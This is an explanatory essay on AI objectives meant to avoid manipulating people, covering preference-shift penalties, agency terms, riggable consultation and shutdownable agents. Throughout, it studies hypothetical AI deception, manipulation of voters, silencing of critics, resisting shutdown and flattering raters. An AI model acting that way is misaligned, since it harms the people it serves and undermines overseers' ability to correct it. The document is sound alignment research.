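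One commenter gave a more speculative reply, based on how a general intelligence might work. If it solves problems by dividing them into smaller ones, the part working on one subproblem must not take over the parts working on others, or the whole system would fail. A capable AI would therefore need some principle of non-interference for its own parts, and people might be able to borrow it. The commenter admitted that the argument doesn't reveal what the principle is. Byrnes answered that human minds aren't literally divided into separate modules, and that people keep the larger goal in the back of their minds while they work on a part of it.

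Byrnes's argument is stronger against some protections than others. An AI needs no view on free will to recognise that it has given someone a false belief about a valley, because it can compare the belief with the valley. If it changes how much someone cares about valleys, there is no similar fact to check. Designers can therefore write a rule against deception with more confidence than a rule against shaping what people ultimately value. Byrnes is also writing about hypothetical AI systems with motivations loosely modelled on the human brain. He declines to comment on language models, which learn how people use the word "manipulation" from a vast number of examples.

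### A penalty for moving minds away from a baseline

To avoid having to define manipulation, designers could try penalising any large change in people's minds. They would then need a baseline for how people's minds would have developed without the AI's influence.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this with simulated users whose preferences changed as they saw more content. The researchers made users with certain preferences more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those preferences.

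The researchers named two courses that users' preferences could take which they considered fairly safe, and treated departures from these as suspect, without trying to say which changes are bad. Users could keep their initial preferences, or they could develop the preferences they would have had with a recommender that chose at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The ideal comparison would be with a user who could see all the content and had full control over how her preferences developed, but nobody can collect data on such a person.

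The penalised recommender had to maximise the expected value of

$$r_{\text{now}} + a\,r_{\text{initial}} + b\,r_{\text{random}}$$

All three terms score the user's engagement with the item she chose. The first uses her current preferences, the second uses her initial ones, and the third uses the preferences she would have had under random recommendations. The weights $a$ and $b$ were both 1 in the experiment. The table shows average totals over 1,000 simulated runs.

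| Measure | Plans one step ahead | Plans far ahead | Plans far ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Same choices, by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Same choices, by preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The recommender that planned far ahead got the most engagement, but its users came to choose things that their original selves would have valued at about zero. The penalty mostly prevented this. The penalty also worked when the recommender trained on a user model learned from records of past behaviour, where the sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

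The rise in the sum is partly automatic, because the penalised recommender was trained on the same three measures that make it up. The researchers describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, which a company might be reluctant to accept. The experiment still shows that designers can give an AI a reason to leave people's minds alone without first deciding what people ought to prefer.

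Unlike the frozen preference model, which took no account of changes to the user's present preferences, this protection makes the score depend on what the real user chooses. If her preferences change, she chooses things her earlier self would have liked less, and the score falls. The penalty therefore gives the AI an incentive to keep her preferences near the baseline. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues warn that optimising the comparison with initial preferences alone would produce a system that actively tries to keep people's preferences static.

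### When the baseline forbids honesty

A penalty on change also penalizes telling people the truth. Suppose the AI is about to flood a valley to make a reservoir. Without the AI, nobody would have planned the reservoir, and the residents would have correctly believed that the valley would stay dry. That belief is the baseline, so telling the residents about the flood moves them away from it and lowers the AI's score. Saying nothing doesn't lower the score, even though the belief is now false.

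Designers could penalise only changes in what people value. Max Harms, who has proposed comparing people's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, defends this version in the discussion of Byrnes's post. The AI could tell him that a shop is closed, which would change his plan to go there, but it could not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Harms accepts that his proposal is a stopgap, because it would discourage the AI from harmless activities such as discussing the history of philosophy.

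The distinction between plans and values is useful, but learning facts can change what people value. Many people care more about pigs once they know how farmers keep them, and a rule against telling them would protect their values by keeping them ignorant. Similarly, some residents might come to care about the valley only when they heard that it was going to disappear.

A different baseline might help. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline in education may be a human tutor rather than no intervention. An AI would then not be penalised for teaching students about as much as a good tutor does. But somebody has to choose the tutor, and that choice determines which changes of mind the AI may cause. Even "no recommender" could mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's system or no platform at all. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that people left to themselves might become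 more polarised, in which case polarisation would count as natural under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough if people were already heading towards addiction, discrimination or violence.

The goal could also define manipulation by reference to the conclusions people would eventually reach on their own, given unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. Influence towards those conclusions would count as advice, and influence away from them as manipulation. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but wonders whether the result is well defined, since a person with literally infinite time to think might go mad. The definition also ignores the AI's methods. If the residents would eventually have approved of the reservoir, a lie that won their approval today would count as advice.

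### When the AI polices other people's influence

A penalty can even give the AI a reason to stop people from persuading one another. Suppose a resident finds out about the flood and delivers leaflets to her neighbours. If the penalty measures how much their opinions have changed since last year, it counts the change no matter who caused it, so the AI can avoid the penalty by intercepting the leaflets.

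Comparing the residents with how they would be in a world without the AI doesn't solve this. In that world there is no reservoir, so nobody writes the leaflet. The change in opinion is therefore an indirect effect of what the AI did, and a penalty meant to protect people's minds still rewards the AI for silencing the woman who wrote the leaflet.

Designers could excuse the AI from responsibility for any change that depends on another person's free decision. The AI could then leave the leaflets alone. But it could also give a newspaper a misleading report, expecting the editor to print it, and blame the editor for what readers came to believe. Limiting the AI's responsibility to what it does directly therefore gives it reason to work through other people, but holding it responsible for everything that follows from its actions gives it reason to control them.

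A reasonable middle course would count an effect the AI causes through others only if the AI chose its action because of that effect. This covers the newspaper but not the leaflets. But it requires the AI, or somebody inspecting it, to identify why it acted, so intent becomes part of the definition again. It also excuses side effects, which were one reason for wanting a baseline.

### A term for human agency

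Designers could reward the AI for keeping people able to run their own lives, rather than for leaving their minds unchanged. Mitelut and colleagues argue that this has to be a separate part of the objective, because an AI that only tries to do what people intend may find it easier to simplify their intentions than to solve their problems. They also doubt that people would notice, since a capable AI might determine the result while leaving someone with a strong sense of having chosen it.

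They measure a person's agency at time $t$ by adding up the goals that she could pursue:

$$F_t = \sum_i f(g_{i,t})$$

Here $f$ scores each available goal, $g_i$, by how much it would contribute to her long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it. The AI then chooses the action that maximises the ordinary reward plus the total agency that everyone affected will have afterwards.

Such a term protects survival, since a dead person has no goals available. It also partly protects authority, because people whose votes have no effect can achieve less. For example, suppose the woman with the farm can go on farming, sell the land or rent it out, and these options score 4, 3 and 2, so her agency is 9. If the AI took away her right to sell and changed nothing else, her agency would fall to 6.

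A plain sum lets a large gain in one option make up for losses in the others. To prevent this, Mitelut and colleagues multiply the new score of any option that has got worse by a factor, $\zeta$. Say the AI's plan would raise farming to 8 but lower selling to 2 and renting to 1. The plain sum would rise from 9 to 11, but if $\zeta$ is 0.2, the adjusted sum is 8 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 8.6, so the plan counts as a loss.

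The formula doesn't work when an option disappears completely, which is the case they were most worried about. If the plan raises farming to 10 and leaves the woman unable to sell or rent, the lost options score zero, and multiplying zero by $\zeta$ still gives zero. The adjusted sum is 10, more than the 9 she started with, so the AI goes ahead. Designers could fix this by subtracting the size of each loss. The two options lost 5 between them, so the plan would score 10 − 5 = 5, below the original 9.

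A harder problem is that the term may not protect her mind. The AI could leave all her options open but persuade her never to want most of them. She would still be able to sell the farm, so the sum would not change. Byrnes criticises Jacob Cannell's proposal to base alignment on empowerment, and Cannell agrees in reply that empowerment is not the same as freedom from manipulation. An AI trying to maximise people's long-term potential might find that manipulating them is the best way to do it, as parents sometimes find with children.

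The AI also has to decide what counts as an option. Mitelut and colleagues include only goals that promote well-being, and argue that AI systems must increasingly make these judgements because people often can't foresee how an action will affect their future. That may be true, but an AI could then remove the woman's right to sell the farm and count no loss of agency, if it judged that selling would be bad for her. The term would protect her authority only over decisions the AI approves of. The designers could count harmful options too, but they would then have to specify how much agency a person loses when the AI keeps her from an overdose.

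Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is limited by the computation it would require, since the AI would have to model the future choices of very many people. Their simulations also suggest that an agency term needs to be combined with some limit on influence, because simulated people's goals and values changed drastically even when the AI's influence on them was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They propose hard limits on how far an AI system can influence what people value.

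### Limits based on people's own wishes

People have preferences about how their preferences may change. Someone may want to be talked into exercising but not into gambling, or want to like opera but not heroin. A goal could use these *meta-preferences* to separate acceptable influence from manipulation, so it would not need one definition of manipulation for everybody.

Kanwal and Tran turn five meta-preferences into conditions that the AI must satisfy while it pursues people's well-being. The limit on how far and how fast it may move people's preferences from a baseline, described earlier, is one of them. The others are as follows:

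- **Inner coherence.** The AI must not set a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values too far against one another. It would break this condition if it helped a father earn money for his family by working so much that he never saw them.
- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back at the end, the person must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences must not be expected to grow.
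- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the AI is of what a person wants, the more it should keep her options open, including her ability to change her beliefs and values.

The first two come with an allowance. The total conflict among a person's preferences, for example, must stay below a number that the designers choose:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\mathrm{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\mathrm{coh}}$$

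$D_{\mathrm{coh}}$ measures how much the layers of her preferences, $\theta_t$, disagree in situation $s_t$, and $\gamma$ can give later conflict less weight. The AI disregards conflict below $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{coh}}$ and rejects any plan that exceeds it, however large the gain. These side constraints allow small effects, so designers don't have to choose between a penalty that gains can outweigh and a total ban. An AI under pressure to score well would still tend to use up each allowance.

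The conditions have to be combined. Reflective endorsement requires the person's approval at the end, and an AI that had thoroughly brainwashed her would get it. Byrnes notes that people should judge influence in advance, because a brainwashed person is happy about it afterwards. The limit on influence would rule out brainwashing, but on its own it would also rule out much good teaching. The designers could raise the limit more safely if the AI also had to keep people's beliefs accurate.

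Epistemic integrity is the condition that handles the reservoir case best. If the residents already suspect that the valley will flood, the lie makes their beliefs less accurate, so it is ruled out no matter how many points it would earn. The condition applies to each belief separately, so the AI can't make up for the lie by teaching them something true about pipes. But if they already believe, wrongly, that the valley is safe, the AI can stay silent, because silence doesn't make that belief less accurate. Kanwal and Tran write only that the AI may help correct errors where it has reliable evidence. To protect these residents, designers would have to require such corrections.

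The formula also counts errors that other people cause. If a neighbour spreads a false rumour about the valley, the residents' beliefs become less accurate unless the AI corrects the rumour or stops him from talking. Correcting it would be fine, but as written the condition doesn't rule out silencing him. The designers would need a further rule about how the AI may respond.

Kanwal and Tran chose these five conditions themselves and describe them as empirically motivated but not uniquely correct. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people directly. A social media company could ask its users how much time they would like to spend on the site next month, and afterwards ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The company may not like the answers, and it might be wrong to respect some of them, such as a man's wish to become more dependent on someone who abuses him.

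A commenter on Byrnes's post tentatively describes another method, from the Alignment Research Center's theory group, that doesn't rely on the verdict of a person the AI has already influenced. The AI imagines the person's future self after each action it could take, and it takes an action only if all these future selves, on the whole, approve of it. If an advertisement could persuade her to want the world filled with paperclips, the self who had seen it would approve, but nearly all the others would hate that future, so the AI wouldn't show it to her.

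The method depends on how much weight each imagined self gets. If one experience would make the woman love cats and no experience would make her love dogs, the verdict depends on how many of the imagined actions include the cats. Someone has to set the weights beforehand and decide which selves to leave out because something has plainly gone wrong with them.

Designers who add meta-preferences to a snapshot goal also have to decide when to record them. If they use last year's, the AI can't loosen its own limits by changing what people will accept. But people last year had never met such an AI, and may have had no preferences about the kinds of influence that later turn out to matter. If the designers use current meta-preferences, people can update the limits as they gain experience, but the AI can gain more freedom by changing those preferences.

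## Can living people be consulted without giving the AI a reason to influence them?

To use people's current wishes, designers have to keep asking for them. They could, for example, let the residents refuse the reservoir or correct the AI's goal if they think it has gone wrong. But once the residents' answers affect the AI's score, the AI has a reason to influence those answers, and a snapshot or counterfactual goal was supposed to remove that reason.

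Armstrong and colleagues warned that a learning process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". They mention an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and indirectly earns reward when the user enters the right one. The algorithm has a reason to tell the user the password, which defeats the purpose of asking. They leave it to future research whether a learning process could be "almost unriggable" and still easy for people to modify.

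### Three ways to score a refusal

The earlier plan is worth 100 if people allow it and 0 if they refuse, and deception cuts the chance of refusal from 0.4 to 0.1. A refusal always stops the plan, but designers can choose how it affects the AI's score. They could count it normally, score the AI as though the chance of refusal stayed at 0.4, or penalise any change in that chance, say by 2 points for each percentage point. The comparison below uses invented numbers to illustrate these options.

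| What happens | Actual chance of refusal | Counted normally | Scored as though 0.4 | Penalty for any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leaves people alone | 0.4 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| AI deceives people | 0.1 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| AI explains the plan honestly | 0.25 | 75 | 60 | 45 |
| AI offers a plan worth 92 that people like better | 0.05 | 87.4 | 55.2 | 17.4 |
| A resident persuades others to object | 0.6 | 40 | 60 | 0 |

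With normal counting, the AI deceives people. If the designers freeze the chance at 0.4, deception gains nothing and takes some effort, so the AI leaves people alone. But it also has no reason to explain anything, and it sticks with its original plan even though people would prefer the other one. If the voting system breaks down and no refusal can get through, the AI still scores 60. Repairing the system would lower its score by 1 point, to 59.

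The frozen chance does give the AI a reason to prepare for a refusal. Suppose it could maintain the old pipes, which would reduce the plan's value to 95 but make a refusal worth 30. Its score would rise from 60 to 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 30 = 69. An AI that counted refusals normally and deceived people would let the pipes decay, because it would score 90 that way and only 88.5 if it maintained them.

The penalty also prevents deception, but it has the same flaw as it did with the leaflets. The resident who persuades her neighbours to object lowers the AI's score by 60 points, compared with 20 under normal counting, so the AI has three times as much to gain by silencing her. Even someone who honestly persuaded them to support the plan would lower the score, to 45 if the chance of refusal fell to 0.25.

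A mixed design does better. If the designers freeze the chance and add 5 points for a working voting system, repairing a broken one raises the score from 60 to 64. They could also reward the AI for explaining the plan honestly. Under normal counting, this reward would have to exceed 15 points, because deception scores 90 and honesty 75. With the chance frozen, it only has to outweigh the effort of explaining.

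The AI would still ignore the plan that people like better. To correct this, designers could score each plan by the chance that residents would refuse it if the AI explained it honestly and did nothing else to influence them. If 5% would still refuse the plan they like better, that plan scores 87.4 and the original scores 75. The AI now responds to what people want, but it can't raise either score by lying to them about the plans.

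But the AI could still influence people before it proposes anything. If the designers base the score on the residents as they are on the day of the proposal, the AI can spend the previous year making them fond of reservoirs and then explain the plan honestly. If only 5% would now refuse the original plan, it scores 95. Designers could prevent this by using the residents as they would have been if the AI had never run, but that would give the AI a counterfactual goal again and ignore everything the residents had learned from living with it. If the designers choose any date in between, the AI still gains by influencing people before that date, and anything people learn after it is still ignored.

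### Whose preferences, and from when?

Carroll and colleagues examined this choice more formally, for an AI that serves one person and can influence what that person wants. They compared eight objectives that differ mainly in which of the person's preferences they use to score each moment.

| Objective | Preferences that score what happens | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to satisfy |
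| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Keeps people to old preferences, and may leave them miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Excludes any improvement the AI could help with |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
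| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable and still permits some influence |
| Privileged reward | A single set that the designers consider correct | Requires somebody to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

Initial reward is a snapshot goal, based on the person's preferences at the start, and natural shifts reward is a counterfactual goal, based on the preferences they would have had without the AI's influence. Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward. All three goals allow what happens to Derek, the reluctant poet, because an AI can serve a set of preferences while leading the person away from them.

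Final reward is attractive because people often judge better in hindsight. But an AI could convert Bob to conspiracy theories in a single step and then win his approval. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, because people rate a response after reading it. This may explain why some models flatter their raters or hide information from them.

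Making the AI short-sighted reduces only some kinds of influence. A shorter horizon leaves it less time to change people and benefit from the change, as with Bob's conversion. But a short-sighted recommender will still choose clickbait, which gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon may prevent this, and Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

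Their own proposal, ParetoUD, is the closest of the eight to a veto that the AI can't manipulate. ("UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability".) A policy $\pi$ qualifies only if every set of preferences $\theta$ that the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

The AI then picks a qualifying policy that it can't improve for one $\theta$ without making it worse for another. Converting Bob doesn't help the AI, because the unconverted Bob keeps his veto whether or not he still exists. But every other possible Bob has a veto too. If the AI could turn a resident into someone who hated clean water, that possible resident could block the water supply. Diana, who is glad of a nudge to exercise only once she has exercised, would not get the nudge.

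These examples are tiny, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They are still fairly strong evidence that no formula settles the matter, since Carroll and colleagues assumed that the AI already knew people's preferences and how they change, so the difficulty doesn't come from the AI's ignorance. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of which self to serve.

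### An AI that doesn't mind when people stop it

Designers could consult people only about whether the AI should stop. The AI would have a fixed goal that nobody could influence, and living people could veto its operation. But it is hard to keep the AI from interfering with the veto. When Soares and colleagues made an AI indifferent to its off-switch, the AI had reason to build machines that ignored the switch.

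Exact indifference is also fragile, because an agent that values a short run and a long run equally will resist shutdown if the long run becomes even slightly better. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences between runs that end at the same time, but none between runs that end at different times, however good or bad those runs are. He compares this to someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still has none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

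Suppose such an agent wants paperclips and people are about to switch it off. If it lets them, it has a 0.9 chance of stopping early with 1 paperclip and a 0.1 chance of stopping later with 3. If it resists, it uses up a paperclip's worth of resources but swaps the chances, so it has a 0.1 chance of stopping early with 0 and a 0.9 chance of stopping later with 2. An ordinary maximiser resists because that yields 1.8 paperclips on average instead of 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each stopping time. Allowing shutdown yields more paperclips if it stops early (1 instead of 0) and if it stops later (3 instead of 2), so it lets people switch it off.

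He proves that, under some further conditions, the agent prefers a prospect $X$ to a prospect $Y$ whenever

$$\sum_i u_i(X_i) > \sum_i u_i(Y_i)$$

Here $u_i(X_i)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the run has length $i$. The probability of each length doesn't appear, so the agent behaves as though it couldn't affect when it stops. This resembles the frozen chance of refusal. Manipulating its overseers to keep itself running would use resources and gain it nothing.

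Thornley's training method gives agents less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports that agents trained this way were significantly less likely to give something up to influence their shutdown time in unfamiliar tests.

The proposal shares the weaknesses of the frozen chance. Thornley doesn't claim that his agents would repair safety measures, and an agent that never gives up anything to change its shutdown time won't give up anything to repair a broken off-switch. The agent might also block the switch by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of it. He recommends installing several separate switches.

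It can also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that makes money for its user can earn \$1 legally or steal \$2. If it steals, people will almost certainly shut it down before it can earn another \$100. On average, working brings in about \$100 and stealing about \$3. The agent steals anyway, because for each possible shutdown time it ends up a dollar richer, so the prospect of being shut down no longer restrains it. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to avoid theft, as often as necessary. That is an advantage, but it depends on people noticing what the agent has done, and the agent may have misled them for reasons unrelated to avoiding shutdown.

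Thornley also concedes that his agents might make arrangements in advance. An agent awaiting a coin toss could build a robot that protects it from shutdown only if the toss goes well. Late shutdowns would then coincide more often with good results, so their average value would rise from 2.5 to about 3.3, while the value of an early shutdown would stay at 2. The agent might get the same benefit by persuading its overseers to promise not to press the button while a project is going well. Thornley expects the cost of such arrangements to deter the agent in most cases. If the robot costs \$1, the two averages add up to about 3.3, compared with 4.5 without the robot.

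The method covers only shutdown. A vote against the reservoir doesn't switch the AI off, so an AI built this way could still manipulate the voters. However, Thornley notes that designers could use similar conditions wherever they want an agent to have preferences within contexts but not between them. They might train an AI to have preferences among plans that people accept, and among plans that people refuse, but no preference between acceptance and refusal. It would then have no reason to spend resources on getting a plan accepted, but it would also have no reason to give up anything to make the plan more acceptable.

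*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a similar separation in a model of an AI assistant that tries to satisfy human preferences. It requires preferences about shutdown and all other preferences to be independent of each other.

Designers might instead want an AI that objects to manipulation itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that Thornley's earlier theorems assume an agent that cares only about the resulting prospects, not about whether it has tried to manipulate its shutdown button. The theorems don't cover an agent that does care about this. Thornley agrees that a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown is worth aiming for, but he thinks it is hard to instil because it depends on complex human preferences. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it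 does so by satisfying the user.

### Delegating to tomorrow's self

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, published by the Alignment Research Center in 2021, is mainly about getting an AI to answer honestly about things it knows and people can't see, such as whether a camera is showing a living person or a moving picture of one. An appendix uses such answers to define a goal:

1. A person today considers the possible people who might exist tomorrow under each of the AI's options, and picks a favourite to delegate to. By default this is a version of the same person. If one version has eaten and the other has missed a meal, the first is the likelier choice.
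2. That delegate picks another in the same way, and so on for a very long time.
3. The AI chooses its action according to how much it predicts the last delegate would like the result.

The delegates are mostly people living ordinary days, unlike the lone emulated person in Christiano's 2012 definition, although any of them may choose to hand over to a machine. Nobody has to judge the distant future until they have had time to grow into the task. The AI has to keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for them to decide how to use these. It doesn't have to predict in detail what they will eventually conclude.

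The proposal assumes that the AI can keep people safe and reasonably happy with relative ease while it does all this, and that it is honest, so that a delegate can tell a healthy person from an actor or an automaton. The AI protects people because each delegate prefers a successor to whom nothing terrible has happened, though no rule requires it to. This is better protection than a bare snapshot goal provides, since the AI has to consider how actual lives are going, day by day. But the chain starts with one person judging what happens to that person, so other people are safe only as far as the delegates care about them.

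If future people evaluate the world they live in, the AI can improve the evaluation by manipulating them into being easy to please. To prevent this, the definition has to assign the evaluation to somebody from another possible future. The inhabitants then depend on the judgement of a person who may not share their preferences, which the report lists among the serious complications.

The delegates' questions won't reveal subtle manipulation. The proposed defence is to average over imagined selves, as a commenter on Byrnes's post described. This defence relies on manipulation being rare unless somebody selects actions very carefully.

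The report gives a counterexample to its own proposal. If people could breathe many different atmospheres but most of them slowly drove people mad, the average self would be mad, and the ordinary atmosphere would look like the manipulation. The report suggests favouring conditions like those humans are adapted to. Simply favouring whatever happens by default would be a mistake, because other manipulators may already be influencing people under those conditions. The report calls this a best guess and leaves open whether it will work.

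### The cost of not asking

If designers abandon consultation, the AI keeps serving values that people may outgrow, which researchers call *value lock-in*. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that nearly every past generation held some values that later generations found abhorrent, so any generation that made its values permanent would probably lock in some grave mistakes.

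Carroll and colleagues show how an AI might enforce mistaken preferences. If the designers record Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI's best policy is to keep him that way. If he recovers, it will convert him again, whatever he now wants. A counterfactual goal would let Bob recover if he would have done so without the AI. But if the AI discovered that some animal suffers far more than anyone had realised, and people changed their minds about how to treat it, the AI would still follow the preferences of people who had never heard of the discovery.

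There are good arguments for using a snapshot of people's values. Values can get worse over time as well as better, and people can lose good ones through propaganda, addiction or fear. A snapshot also protects people from manipulators other than the AI. If the snapshot includes a wish for people to remain free to reflect, as Leake hopes, it may leave almost everything else open to change.

A live goal also doesn't guarantee that people's values will keep developing. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues describe a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write. In records of real conversations, they found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models. The drops are consistent with such a loop, though other changes at the time of a release might also explain them.

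How the arguments balance depends partly on how likely the AI is to manipulate the people it consults. Suppose a snapshot has a 30% chance of containing a serious mistake. Serving it is worth 100 if it is sound and 40 if it is mistaken, for an average of 82. Consulting people would correct the mistake and be worth 100, unless the AI manipulated them, which would be worth 20. If the probability of manipulation is $p$, consultation is worth

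$$100 - 80p$$

This is more than 82 as long as $p$ is below 0.225. $p$ will rise as the AI gets better at persuasion, and an older snapshot is more likely to contain a mistake that people have since recognised. So consulting living people and not consulting them may both become more dangerous over time.

One compromise is to take a new snapshot every ten years. Carroll and colleagues doubt that periodic updates are enough, because people who are already locked in may ask to stay as they are. An AI serving the old snapshot would also have a reason to influence the new one, because it can expect its successor to follow the new one. Designers could remove that reason by scoring the AI only on what happens up to the day of the new snapshot, but then the AI would have no reason to prevent the reservoir from bursting the day after.

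One participant in *How is ARC planning to use ELK* argues that people should choose when and how AI enters their moral deliberation, rather than be forced into it by competitive pressure to deploy AI. Delay would also help with the incentive problem, because an AI can't influence what people settled before it was switched on.
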